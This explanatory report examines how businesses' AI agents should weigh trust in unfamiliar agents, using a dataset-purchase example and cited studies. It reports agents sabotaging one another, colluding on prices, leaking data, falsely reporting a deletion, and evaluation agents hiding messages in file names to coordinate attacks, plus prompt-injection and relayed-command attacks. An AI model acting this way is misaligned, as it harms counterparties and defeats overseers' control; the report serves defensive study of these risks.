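# Dealing with unfamiliar AI agents: the security risks of first interactions, and trust that grows in stages

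## What is an unfamiliar agent, and what does it mean to trust one?

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to take actions on someone's behalf, such as sending messages, running software tools or making payments. Most current agents run a large language model in a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model reads the result and plans again until the task ends. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes this design. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. When agents with different principals deal with each other, each is the other's counterparty.

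An agent is unfamiliar when the party dealing with it has little or no evidence about it. Merchants have always faced the same basic problem when deciding how much to pay a new supplier in advance. With AI agents, the problem arises in transactions that take seconds, are often worth a few cents, and happen without a person reading the messages.

### Where agents of different owners meet

Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce*, expect retailers, banks, insurers and logistics firms to deal increasingly with software that represents their customers. Some of the infrastructure already exists. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents find one another, exchange messages and keep track of a shared task, and open registries such as ERC-8004 provide a public place to look up unfamiliar agents. But a shared protocol does not guarantee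 that an agent will behave well. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that the messaging protocols specify how parties communicate and leave trust to whoever builds on them.

One widely used payment protocol is x402, which the crypto company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. A buyer's software requests something from a server, and the server returns a price. The software then repeats the request with a signed payment authorisation attached, and an intermediary (the "facilitator") checks the authorisation and records the transfer on a blockchain. Hodge (2026) points out in *Who's Actually Paying?* that no human approves the payment at any stage. The buyer commits its money before it sees the goods, and it may be unable to recover that money if the deal goes wrong, since Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* finds no settled method for reversing a bad payment once money moves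 through chains of agents.

How common this is depends heavily on what one counts. Base, one of several blockchains that carry x402 payments, had carried only about 1,500 of them by the middle of 2025 and over 138 million by the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the analytics firm Chainalysis reported in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026). Over 87% were for less than ten cents. Developers load a wallet with digital dollars, and the agent spends them on live web data, computing power and code tools.

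The count is a poor guide to real trade, however. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that an interested party can inflate it almost for free, because the facilitator pays the network fee and nothing on the blockchain reveals who controls a payment. Hodge, writing for the analytics company TRM Labs, started from $52.7 million of x402 payments on three blockchains. He removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers. That left $25.62 million, of which between 0.6% and 7.5% looked like the work of agents rather than ordinary scripts. That is roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over sixteen months, a small sum for a payment system. The true share could be higher, because Hodge's tests exclude any payer that keeps paying the same price, and many agents may do that. But the tests cover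 only the payer, and the seller may well be an ordinary web service with no agent behind it.

Larger companies are cautious too. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026 and found that few organisations deliberately connect agents to one another. Walmart, for instance, uses Pactum's agents to negotiate with suppliers, but people still negotiate for the suppliers. The researchers spoke with a selection of firms rather than conducting a survey, and they probably missed some contact between agents, because agents also turn up unannounced. A customer-service system that its owner tested on people may now be talking to a customer's agent, and the owner has no reliable way to tell.

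Multi-agent security is the research field that covers these problems. It dates from a 2023 workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, define it as the study of threats that arise or grow through interactions among agents, along with the defences and the trade-offs those defences involve. They argue for a separate field because agents that are safe individually can still form an unsafe system. Reid and colleagues give the example of two agents that share an order form for 18 units of coffee, with delivery on 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads 18 crates on 3 July. Neither agent has malfunctioned, and testing either one alone might never reveal the fault. Much of the field is anticipatory, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues set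 out to describe threats that such systems make possible but that few people have yet seen in practice.

An earlier survey, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), lists commitment and trust problems among seven conditions that lead multi-agent systems to fail. Part of the concern is that two agents may never make a deal that would benefit both, because neither can rely on the other. A buyer that refuses to deal with strangers avoids being cheated by them, but also gives up any gains from trading with them.

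### A first order for a dataset

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a firm's buying agent needs cleaned datasets (tables with errors and duplicates removed). It finds a supplier agent it has never dealt with, which requires a payment of *s* in advance. If the supplier delivers honestly, the data are worth 1.2*s* to the buyer, and the work costs the supplier 0.7*s*. If the supplier cheats, it keeps the money and sends a worthless file, which we assume costs it nothing, and the buyer loses *s*. Suppose also that one new supplier in five is dishonest. These figures are illustrative.

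| Outcome of an order for *s* | Buyer | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Honest delivery | +0.2*s* | +0.3*s* |
| Cheating | −*s* | +*s* |
| No order | 0 | 0 |

Put *s* at $100. An honest deal leaves the buyer $20 better off and the supplier $30. Cheating brings the supplier $100, so it gains an extra $70, the cost of the work it skipped. The buyer needs five honest deals to earn back one theft, and with one supplier in five dishonest it gets only four. If every dishonest supplier cheats at the first chance, the buyer's average result on a first order is

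0.8 × $20 − 0.2 × $100 = −$4.

A buyer that places blind $100 orders with strangers would break even if one supplier in six were dishonest. Since one in five is, it loses a little money on average. But the other four would make good suppliers, and a buyer that refuses to deal with any strangers gives up $20 on every order it could have placed with an honest one.

### Trust as an amount

Trust can be defined as the exposure one side accepts in an interaction, meaning the most it can lose if the counterparty behaves as badly as it can. For a firm writing purchasing rules for software, this definition is more useful than the everyday sense of trust as a feeling or a belief about someone's character. A buying agent that pays $100 in advance trusts the supplier with $100, whatever it may have recorded about the supplier's reliability. It can be reasonable to trust the same supplier with $5 but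 not with $500.

Exposure differs from average loss. In the example, the exposure is $100 and the average loss is $4. Exposure can also exceed the price. If the buying agent uploads the firm's customer list so that the supplier can match records, the firm also risks the cost of that list being misused. The delivered file may be a hazard too, since text in it can make the buying agent follow someone else's instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. Changing the payment terms shifts exposure but doesn't remove it, because one party has to go first. If the buyer paid only after delivery, its $100 would be safe until then, but the supplier would have $70 worth of work at risk.

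Reid and colleagues distinguish trust, a stance one party takes towards another, from trustworthiness, the property of the other party that would justify that stance. A firm may have grounds for trust because it deployed the other agent itself or because a third party vouches for it, as a marketplace might for its members. Otherwise, the firm can only judge the agent by its behaviour. Reid and colleagues think a hostile counterparty can manipulate that evidence so easily that, without trustworthy public infrastructure, nobody can reliably establish trustworthiness on the open internet. They advise treating any counterparty there as a possible adversary, however cooperative it looks.

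Reid and colleagues also recommend exposure limits, meaning an explicit policy on which outside agents a firm's own agents may deal with, at what stakes, after which checks, and when to withdraw. The earlier advice, taken alone, sounds like a rule never to trust a stranger, but it is compatible with exposure limits if trust is a matter of degree, since a buyer can be very suspicious of a supplier and still risk $5 on it.

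What the supplier does with the $5 is then evidence. A track record is evidence of how a counterparty behaved in earlier interactions. A reputation is a track record, or a score based on one, that somebody shares with others who were not there. Staged trust is a rule that sets a low limit on exposure to a new counterparty, then raises or lowers it as evidence comes in. The buying agent might cap its first order at $5, raise the cap after each good delivery, and cut it to zero after a worthless one. Whether that is wise depends on how well a good delivery at $5 predicts a good one at $500, and it may be a poor predictor.

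### Who is it, can it do the job, and will it cheat?

Before the buying agent sets a limit, its principal wants to know who the supplier is, whether it can clean data, and whether it will act honestly when it could gain by cheating. People often treat a good answer to one of these questions as an answer to all of them.

Identity concerns which principal the agent acts for, and whether it is the same agent as last time. Confirming it gives the buyer someone to pursue and a name to attach a track record to, but does not make the data any cleaner. Google's AP2 payment standard, for example, provides a way to verify that a user authorised an agent's purchase. This helps a seller check that an order is genuine, but does not help the buyer assess the seller's goods. On x402, even the name is often missing. Registries let people declare that they own an agent's address, but Hodge observes that these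 declarations are voluntary and unverified, and that most participants make none.

Ability is easier to test, at least in part. The buyer can send a sample table with known errors in it and count how many the supplier removes. One success proves that the supplier can do the task, but not that it will do it every time. Reid and colleagues stress that language-model agents are strong in some domains and weak in others, and that they are sensitive to small changes in wording. An agent that cleans English addresses well might do badly with Vietnamese ones.

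Honesty is hard to test. Specialists in testing AI systems distinguish capability, what a system can do, from propensity, what it tends to do under real conditions. A sample job measures capability in a setting where there is nothing to steal. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent that performs well in a test environment may behave differently in production, where the incentives are different. This makes it hard to detect an opportunist, a counterparty that behaves well only as long as that pays better than cheating. An opportunist can deliver a perfect $5 file in the hope of a $500 order, and nobody could tell it from an honest supplier by looking at the $5 file. In the example, the temptation to cheat is 0.7*s*, so it grows in proportion to the order, from $3.50 on the small one to $350 on the large one.

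Bad results are ambiguous too. A supplier that delivers a file full of errors may have been unable to do better or may not have tried. The buyer's loss is the same either way, but the sensible response differs, because a clearer order or a simpler job may fix incompetence, while a clearer order won't stop a supplier from cheating.

### New to whom?

A supplier that is new to one buyer may have sold to a hundred other firms that know how it behaved. The buyer has trouble getting that evidence and must rely on the supplier's reputation, and therefore on whoever passes it on.

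Or the supplier may be new to everyone, so nobody can provide a reference. Such agents are cheap to produce. Hammond and colleagues note that developers can easily duplicate AI systems, which spreads the cost of training one over millions of copies. A supplier with no record may be an honest start-up, or a cheat who has dropped a name that other buyers had learned to avoid.

The least obvious case is a supplier agent whose name the buyer knows but whose parts have changed. An agent consists of a model, the software that runs it, its tools, its memory and its instructions, and the principal can replace any of them overnight and keep the name. The change may be a routine model upgrade or a new set of instructions, but it may also be the work of a new owner or an intruder. The buyer cannot check because, as Reid and colleagues point out, a firm cannot see the design, configuration or running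 state of an agent in another organisation. Two hundred good deliveries may therefore have come from a different combination of parts than the one the buyer is now dealing with.

After a supplier agent's model is upgraded, how much its old record still counts depends on what the buyer wants to know. The buyer can pursue the company behind the agent as easily as before. The agent's skill at cleaning data may have gone up or down, and a fresh sample would help to show which. If the company's own policy kept the agent honest, the upgrade may make little difference to its honesty, but if the honesty came from the old model, the buyer is dealing with an unfamiliar agent again.

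## Why does a new agent warrant more caution than a known one?

The first reason to treat a new supplier agent with more caution than a known one is that the buyer has no evidence of how it behaves, though most new agents may well be honest. A supplier that has delivered two hundred good files could still cheat on a much larger order, but the buyer has at least seen how it handles ordinary ones. With a newcomer, the buyer can only go by what it knows about newcomers in general.

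Newcomers also tend to have less to lose. In the dataset example, a supplier earns $30 on each $100 order it fills honestly and gains an extra $70 by cheating on one. If it loses three later orders of that size by cheating, it gives up $90 to gain $70 and would have done better to deliver. A regular supplier usually has that much future business at stake, while a supplier making a single sale has none. A start-up that hopes for repeat orders has good reason to deliver the first one, but a buyer can't rely on its saying so, because a cheat would say the same. The firm behind a new agent may also have a reputation of its own, so Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a set of experiments by the developer of the Claude models, slightly overstates the point when it describes AI agents in general as having "no reputation to lose".

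Newcomers are also likely to be dishonest more often than suppliers as a whole, because a cheat that buyers have rejected elsewhere can return under a new name. Suppose a market has 100 suppliers, four of them dishonest. Over a year, each of the 96 honest suppliers appears as a newcomer once, while each dishonest one changes its name every two months and so appears six times. Of the 120 newcomers that buyers meet, 24 are dishonest. That is one in five, so a buyer who assumed the overall rate of one in 25 would underestimate the risk.

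The reasons so far apply to human strangers too, but the last one is specific to software that reads. A purchasing manager can read a stranger's sales pitch and throw it away without harm. An agent that reads the same pitch may follow an instruction planted in it, so the harm can come before the buyer has ordered anything or learned anything about the sender.

### When does a first order pay?

Suppose a share *q* of new suppliers is dishonest and always cheats. The buyer's average result on a one-off order of *s* is

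(1 − *q*) × 0.2*s* − *q* × *s*.

This equals zero when *q* = 0.2/1.2, so the break-even share is one in six. At one in five, the buyer loses 4% of what it spends.

Placing a smaller order reduces the expected loss but doesn't turn it into a profit. A $100 order loses $4 on average, and a $5 order still loses 20 cents. A small first order therefore makes sense only if it could lead to later ones, and the buyer has to count the expected loss as a cost of finding out whether the supplier is reliable.

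Evidence about a supplier greatly changes the expected value of an order. If the chance of cheating, based on a supplier's record, is one in fifty, the same $100 order is worth 0.98 × $20 − 0.02 × $100 = $17.60 to the buyer, even if the supplier's prices and the quality of its honest work are identical to a newcomer's.

In the example so far, the buyer can lose only what it pays. If a dishonest supplier can also do $400 of damage, for instance by sending a file that makes the buying agent send out confidential data, the buyer can tolerate far fewer dishonest suppliers.

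| First order | Gain if honest | Loss if dishonest | Break-even share of dishonest suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $20 | $100 | 1 in 6 |
| $100, with a profit of only 5% | $5 | $100 | 1 in 21 |
| $100, with $400 of further damage | $20 | $500 | 1 in 26 |
| $5, with $400 of further damage | $1 | $405 | 1 in 406 |

The small order is the worst deal because the damage stays at $400 while the possible profit falls to a dollar. Capping the price therefore limits the buyer's exposure only if the buyer also limits what an unfamiliar agent's messages and files can trigger.

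This calculation depends on the share of newcomers that are dishonest, which the buyer has to guess. If one in ten were dishonest, the plain $100 order would make $8 on average, and a buyer that refused it would give up that expected profit. The calculation supports caution only in some markets, where cheats are common enough or the profit from honest trades is small enough.

### Instructions hidden in messages

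Prompt injection works because a language model receives its principal's instructions and a stranger's message as one stream of text, with no reliable marker of which part it should obey. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) regard this as a structural feature of such agents and doubt that anyone can fix it like an ordinary bug. However, models differ a lot in how often the attack works on them.

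*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, where customers' agents search for invented restaurants and contractors, talk to the businesses' agents and pay them. In one experiment, a business put manipulative text in its own description, using either ordinary sales tricks, such as fake awards, fake reviews or scare stories about competitors, or fake system instructions to choose that business. Customers' agents running on GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the manipulative business when it used fake instructions. The small models also paid more to businesses with fake awards and reviews. None of the tactics had much effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

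This is encouraging, since agents running on stronger models may ignore crude attacks. But the result may not hold in larger systems. Microsoft later reported that even frontier models such as GPT-5 struggled in networks of agents, where single malicious messages spread between agents.

Agents also seem more likely to follow a harmful instruction when another agent passes it on. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tried to get 18 models to install malicious software on a test machine. They gave the agent the instruction directly, hid it in a document the agent would look up, or had one agent read such a document and ask a second agent to run the command. The direct instruction worked on 17 models and the hidden one on 15. When the request came from another agent, all 18 complied, including a version of Llama 4 that had resisted the other two methods.

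The scoring favoured the attacker, because each model faced six versions of the attack up to three times each, and one success was enough to count the model as vulnerable. But the scoring doesn't fully explain the gap, since the most effective wording worked on every model when delivered through another agent and on 78% of them when delivered through a document.

A more serious difficulty is that both agents belonged to the same system, and the second one's job was to carry out what the first one asked. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a well-designed buying agent would treat an unfamiliar outside supplier. It does suggest what could happen if a firm connected a supplier's agent to its own system as though it were another in-house component, since the supplier's requests would then have the same standing as those from the firm's own agents. The models also date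 from July 2025 or earlier, and their operating instructions mentioned security only briefly.

Lupinacci and colleagues then repeated the test on three of the models with narrower tools. When the second agent could only run a network check, the attack failed because the agent took only the network address it needed from the message. When it had a file-search tool that could also launch other programs, the attack worked on all three models. For the buyer in the example, opening a stranger's file with an agent that can't send email or run programs looks safer than trusting the model to spot the trick.

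### Leaks, false reports and wasted resources

A hostile counterparty can do a lot of harm without hidden instructions, often just by asking. Shapira and colleagues gave six agents their own virtual machines, email accounts, memory that lasted between conversations, and access to the chat platform Discord. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, and the organisers encouraged the researchers to try to break things.

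Several agents leaked information to people who had no right to it. One researcher cited a deadline to get a list of 124 email records from another person's agent, and then got the text of nine emails unrelated to him. Another agent refused to give out a Social Security number from an email, then forwarded the whole email with the number still in it. A supplier could similarly ask a buying agent for the background to an order, which might include the buyer's budget and the prices quoted by competing suppliers.

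Agents also gave false reports without anyone intending to deceive. One said it had deleted a secret, but the email containing the secret was still in the owner's mailbox. If a supplier agent reports that it has checked a dataset for duplicates, the report may be wrong even when the supplier is honest. Honest agents can also pass on deliberate falsehoods. A researcher posing as an agent's owner got the agent to send a fabricated accusation against someone to its whole mailing list.

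Wasting an agent's resources was also easy. A researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages, and they kept going for about an hour. A request to monitor a file left two programs running with no stopping point, and about ten emails with large attachments disabled a mail server. Such requests take the sender almost no effort, but the agent's owner pays for the computing.

This does not show that ordinary commercial agents are equally exposed. The strangers were mostly people, and the organisers had given the agents unrestricted access to their machines, against the software's security advice. Shapira and colleagues looked for failures that could happen and did not try to estimate how often they do. They also report failed attacks. One agent decoded a hidden message that would have turned it into a channel for attacking other agents, and refused to post it. It also rejected more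 than 14 variations of a request that used fake tags to claim special authority.

The obvious defence against false reports is to compare sources. Anthropic tested whether its models would do this unprompted. In each run, a "listener" agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't observe. It relied on overlapping reports from four scripted "scouts", one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable, but a careful listener could work this out because the false reports would eventually contradict the honest ones. As the rate of lying increased, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5, a more capable model, stayed near 85%.

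Newer models generally did better, so AI agents can become less gullible. But the listener had advantages that a buyer usually lacks on a first order. It heard from three honest sources about overlapping facts and could watch the liar over several rounds. A buyer with one file from one new supplier has nothing to compare it with, unless it pays for a second copy or checks the work itself.

### Bad terms

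A seller can also take advantage of a buying agent without lying. In the Microsoft market, customers' agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and rarely chose the third. The most balanced result came from GPT-4.1 dealing with contractors, where the first offer won 60% of the time and the third won 13%. When the offers aren't equally good, a seller can charge too much and still win by answering quickly.

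When the search returned a hundred businesses instead of three, customers ended up worse off, by about 4% with GPT-4o and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the agents start more conversations with unsuitable businesses and then accept a poor early offer from one of them. The market in these tests was static, so customers' agents could not learn from bad purchases, and a business that overcharged one customer was unknown to the next. Repeated dealing might correct some of this, because a buyer that remembered the last bad price could at least wait for a second offer.

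But sellers can also benefit from repeated dealings. Anthropic placed three to eight selling agents in a pricing game, where each had the same costs and aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed the channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. A buyer who had known these sellers for years might still overpay.

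### Familiar agents fail too

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI had built the agents itself, so they were familiar to it and to one another. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes how the agents used file names inside a compromised internal software store as a hidden message board, where they shared methods of attack. In their written reasoning, some agents gave their peers' ongoing attacks as a reason to continue. OpenAI believes that training the agents to work as subordinates in a larger group made them more inclined to defer to one another.

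The evidence is limited. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the evaluation and was using models whose refusals of cybersecurity requests had been weakened. Anderson also thinks the agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so their peers' example may have encouraged a search they had already begun. He calls his reading somewhat speculative.

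The incident shows that knowing where an agent comes from is a poor reason to relax controls. Lupinacci and colleagues' experiment supports this, because the attack worked best when it came from inside the system. The incident doesn't show that known agents are as risky as new ones, since there were no new ones to compare them with, and these agents weren't trading partners with a record of completed deals.

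Anderson also argues that when one copy of a model starts to misbehave in some situation, other copies in the same situation are likely to follow. Anthropic saw something similar in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but all do better if nobody cheats. Its agents settled on the same strategy and all cheated at the same time. For a buyer, ten well-known suppliers that run on one model may offer much less protection than ten independent firms, because whatever makes one of them misbehave could affect the rest.

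A known agent can also pass on a stranger's instructions. In one of Shapira and colleagues' cases, a researcher persuaded an agent to adopt rules kept in an online document that he could still edit. He later added harmful instructions. The agent refused about half the time at first, but after he reworded them it complied in every case. It also shared the link with another agent unprompted. The second agent received the link from a familiar source, and nothing about that source would have revealed the researcher's involvement.

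Familiar suppliers can account for more of a buyer's losses than new ones, because the buyer trusts them with more. A one-in-five chance of losing a $5 order to a new supplier costs the buyer $1 on average, while a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing a $5,000 order to a familiar one costs $50. The new supplier is still riskier per dollar, but a firm that checks only new suppliers may overlook the larger source of its losses.

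### When suspicion does the damage

Suspicion can cost more than the profit a buyer gives up when it turns away honest strangers, as two more of Anthropic's experiments suggest.

In the first, groups of four agents chose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts they all shared pointed to the wrong option, and the facts that showed which option was right were scattered among individual members. The group could choose correctly only if an agent recognised that its own information was important and the others believed it over the apparent consensus. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time. Over 400 runs for each model, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups on the other models.

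Distrust is probably only part of the explanation, because a group also fails if the member with the important fact never mentions it or gives up too early. Still, the result is a reason not to adopt a rule of believing newcomers only when others say the same. That rule would protect the listener from the lying scout, but it would also make the group discard the one report it needed. Anthropic concludes that no single level of trust can fix both faults, since lowering it to catch liars makes agents more likely to ignore a lone honest witness.

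The other experiment put three copies of one model on a shared system. Each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others were there. All the models Anthropic tested soon treated the other agents as saboteurs and sabotaged them in return. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down the others' programs, and disguised their own code as someone else's. Each model had 120 runs of up to four hours. 98% of Mythos 5's runs ended in a truce, though in some of these an agent first locked the others out and later reversed it. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

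The agents were right that something was undoing their work, but they were wrong about why. Each of the others was following a legitimate instruction that happened to conflict with theirs. The runs that ended well often did so after the agents explained their instructions to one another and asked for a human to step in. Similarly, a buyer that receives a useless file from a new supplier can see the damage but can't tell whether the supplier meant it.

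Retaliation did the harm here, and caution doesn't require it. A buyer can keep a new supplier's first order small, open the supplier's files with an agent that has few permissions, and still assume that a bad delivery may be an honest mistake. If the supplier turns out to be honest, the buyer loses some profit and a little time. But an agent that locks out a counterparty on a false suspicion does damage it may not be able to undo, and gives an honest counterparty a reason to distrust it in turn.

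## What can be checked before anything is at stake?

Before the buying agent risks $100, or even $5, it can collect some evidence about the supplier. The easiest to get is the supplier's description of itself. In Google's Agent2Agent protocol, each agent publishes an "agent card" listing its identity, skills and contact details. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, point out that a signature on such a card protects it from tampering but doesn't make it true. A supplier can list data cleaning as a skill without being any good at it. Stronger checks rely on someone else's word or on something the buyer can test.

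### Who sent the message?

A cryptographic signature ties a message to whoever holds a secret key. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose a way for agents to sign their web requests. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address. The agent signs each request with the matching secret key and attaches the address, so the receiving site can fetch the public key and check the signature. Older methods of identifying agents are weaker because anyone can copy the name a program gives for itself, and a block of network addresses may belong to a cloud company that rents them to many customers.

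A valid signature proves that the message was signed with the secret key matching a public key published at that address. The site has to trust the operator to protect the secret key, and the web's ordinary security to deliver the right public key. Anyone who steals the secret key can sign as the operator, and someone who obtains a signed request may be able to resend it until it expires. Meunier and Major state that the signature doesn't establish who runs the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator can also abandon its address and set up another.

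Few agents sign their requests so far. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents from public information up to the end of 2025, of which only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six others identified themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers, so their traffic resembled a person's. ChatGPT Agent's signature confirms only which product sent a request, so a site can't tell which of the product's many users is the principal.

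### What did the principal allow?

The supplier, too, needs evidence that the firm behind the buying agent agreed to spend $100. The AP2 payment standard provides this in a "mandate", a signed record of what the user authorised. It can include a spending limit, a summary of the purchase and whether a person was present. The supplier has to trust whoever confirmed that the signature was the user's.

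Hu and Rong note that a mandate proves authorisation but doesn't show whether the agent's reasoning was sound. Suppose hidden text on a web page persuades the buying agent to choose a worthless dataset for $90. If the mandate only sets a limit of $100, the purchase complies with the mandate.

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for organisations that expect to deal with customers' agents, recommends three checks on every request that matters. The organisation confirms who sent the request, confirms that the customer's permission is still valid and covers this exact action, and then applies its own limits, such as a spending cap or asking the customer again before anything irreversible. It needs its own limits because a hijacked agent will ignore the permission it carries, and many agents may carry no evidence at all. For example, an agent that works inside a customer's browser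 can look exactly like the customer.

Loosemore thinks early payment schemes show that signed permissions can work, but he doesn't know whether they will suit areas such as housing or health. It is hard to turn an instruction into limits that another organisation can check. "Find us a good dataset" is much harder to check than "spend at most $100".

### Who vouches for the supplier?

A third party, such as an auditor, can sign a certificate stating that the supplier is who it claims to be or has passed an inspection. Hu and Rong consider this particularly useful for language-model agents, because no clever prompt can produce an auditor's valid signature. But the buyer then depends on the auditor, which may be careless, compromised or too close to the companies it certifies.

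Certificates also fail in more ordinary ways. The auditor may be slow to withdraw one, or a buyer may take a certificate for one kind of work as proof of competence in another. If the certificate isn't securely tied to the agent's own key, a different agent can present it. And if the supplier replaces its model after the audit, the certificate is still genuine but describes the previous agent.

Hardware attestation could partly close that gap. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement of which program is running there, so a buyer could confirm that the supplier's software is the version the auditor inspected. The buyer still has to trust the chip and its manufacturer, and Hu and Rong warn that attackers may extract information from the hardware or tamper with it before delivery. The statement also covers only what runs in the sealed area. Staufer and colleagues found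 that most agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a supplier might attest to its own software while the model that makes the decisions runs on another company's machines. Even a perfect attestation would confirm only that the program is the expected one, not whether the supplier wrote it to cheat.

### Has anyone tested it?

Published safety tests could show how an agent behaves, but developers had published no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents in the index. Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for only three. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a safety report on the agent itself, rather than on the model inside it.

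An agent's behavior depends on its tools, memory and instructions as well as its underlying model. A test of how the model answers questions may not reveal that an agent built on it will forward a confidential email. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer complains that many developers concentrate on the model and disclose little or nothing about the safety of the agent.

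Some of the developers with missing reports may have tested privately. Staufer and colleagues used public documents and correspondence, and companies gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries. But private tests don't help a stranger who can't see the results. The index also covers popular products from prominent companies, so an agent from a small supplier probably comes with even less evidence.

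When a developer does report a test, the buyer has to trust the developer to report failures as well as successes. HubSpot, for example, discloses that a security firm tried to break into its Breeze agents, but gives no methods or results. A published test can also go out of date, as a certificate can.

### A trial with made-up data

The buyer can also run its own test, such as the sample table with known errors. Using made-up data reveals nothing confidential to the supplier, and opening the returned file on a machine cut off from the firm's systems leaves a malicious file little to attack.

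The trial measures ability on one task. The buyer has to trust its own choice of test, and it has to trust the isolation, which can fail if the file exploits a flaw and escapes. Hu and Rong add that a firm that believes its isolation is perfect may become complacent and stop watching for trouble. Isolation also protects the buyer only during the trial. If the agent that read the file keeps a memory of it, an instruction planted in the file could resurface in later work.

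How much a pass reveals about honesty depends on whether cheats can do the job. Suppose again that one new supplier in five is dishonest, and that 90% of honest suppliers pass the trial. If half the dishonest ones can't clean data and therefore fail, the dishonest share of those that pass is

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 12%.

Among suppliers that passed, the dishonest share is below the break-even point of one in six, so a $100 order from one of them makes about $5 on average instead of losing $4. But if dishonest suppliers are just as skilled and 90% of them pass too, their share stays at one in five and the order still loses $4 on average. An unskilled cheat could also pay an honest supplier to do the trial, and some agents may behave differently when they can tell a trial from a real order.

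### Why Hu and Rong favour a combination

Hu and Rong compare six foundations for trust between agents. The examples here apply them to the dataset order.

| Trust model | Example | One way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The supplier lists data cleaning as a skill | It can't clean data |
| Brief | An auditor certifies the supplier | The agent has changed since the audit |
| Proof | A chip confirms which software ran | The software itself is harmful |
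| Stake | The supplier posts a bond, a deposit it forfeits if it cheats | Nobody can establish that it cheated |
| Reputation | Other buyers report good deliveries | The reports are fake |
| Constraint | The buyer opens the file on an isolated machine | The file is safe but worthless |

Hu and Rong favour combining methods because one can often cover another's weakness. A bond deters cheating only if someone can prove that the supplier cheated, and a signed record of what it delivered can show this. Proofs give strong assurance, but they take a lot of computation and work only for tasks that a machine can verify. Hu and Rong would require proofs and bonds for actions that could do serious harm, use certificates to establish who an agent is, and use reputation to help choose among candidates. They would restrict every agent's permissions throughout. For a query that changes nothing, they would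 accept the agent's own description and whatever certificates it has.

This seems sensible for a market where most payments are below ten cents and an elaborate check could cost more than the order. However, Hu and Rong based their conclusion on a comparison of designs and did not test a combined system. Several checks can also share a weakness. If one company verifies the supplier's identity, certifies its work and issues its reputation score, an attacker who broke into that company could falsify all three.

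### Tiers and scores that travel with an agent

A buying agent that meets many unfamiliar agents can't investigate each one from scratch. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) proposes standard labels and scores that an agent could carry from one counterparty to the next. AGTP is a proposed protocol for agents, and the specification is an Internet-Draft, a working document circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards.

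Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and an individual one such as Hood's is a proposal without official standing. Meunier and Major's signature scheme also began as an individual draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (2026), which carries a notice that the IETF does not endorse it. An IETF working group has since adopted a successor, which is also unfinished.

Hood's tiers describe how well an agent's identity has been verified. For Tier 1, the registrant must prove control of a web domain, enter the registration in a public log that reveals tampering, or prove control of both a domain and a blockchain address. Tier 1 agents can take part in financial transactions. A Tier 2 agent names an organisation without proof, carries a warning and is limited to queries by default. Tier 3 is for testing only. The log route doesn't require control of a domain, so two Tier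 1 agents may have qualified on quite different evidence of who is behind them.

A separate score from 0 to 1 rates an agent's behaviour. The June 2026 version of the draft recommends starting new agents between 0.40 and 0.60. Hood separates the score from the tier because a well-identified agent can still behave badly, so a Tier 1 agent might score 0.30 and a Tier 2 agent 0.85. The issuer signs each score together with the time it was calculated, and Hood recommends using scores no more than 30 seconds old for purchases. This prevents an agent from showing an old score after its rating has dropped. However, a newly calculated score may still be based on old behaviour, such as deliveries from last year.

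Each issuer chooses its own scoring formula, as credit bureaus do. A score of 0.80 therefore doesn't mean an 80% chance of honest delivery, and another issuer's 0.80 may mean something else. The buyer in the example needs to know whether the chance of cheating is above or below one in six, and it can't work that out from the score alone.

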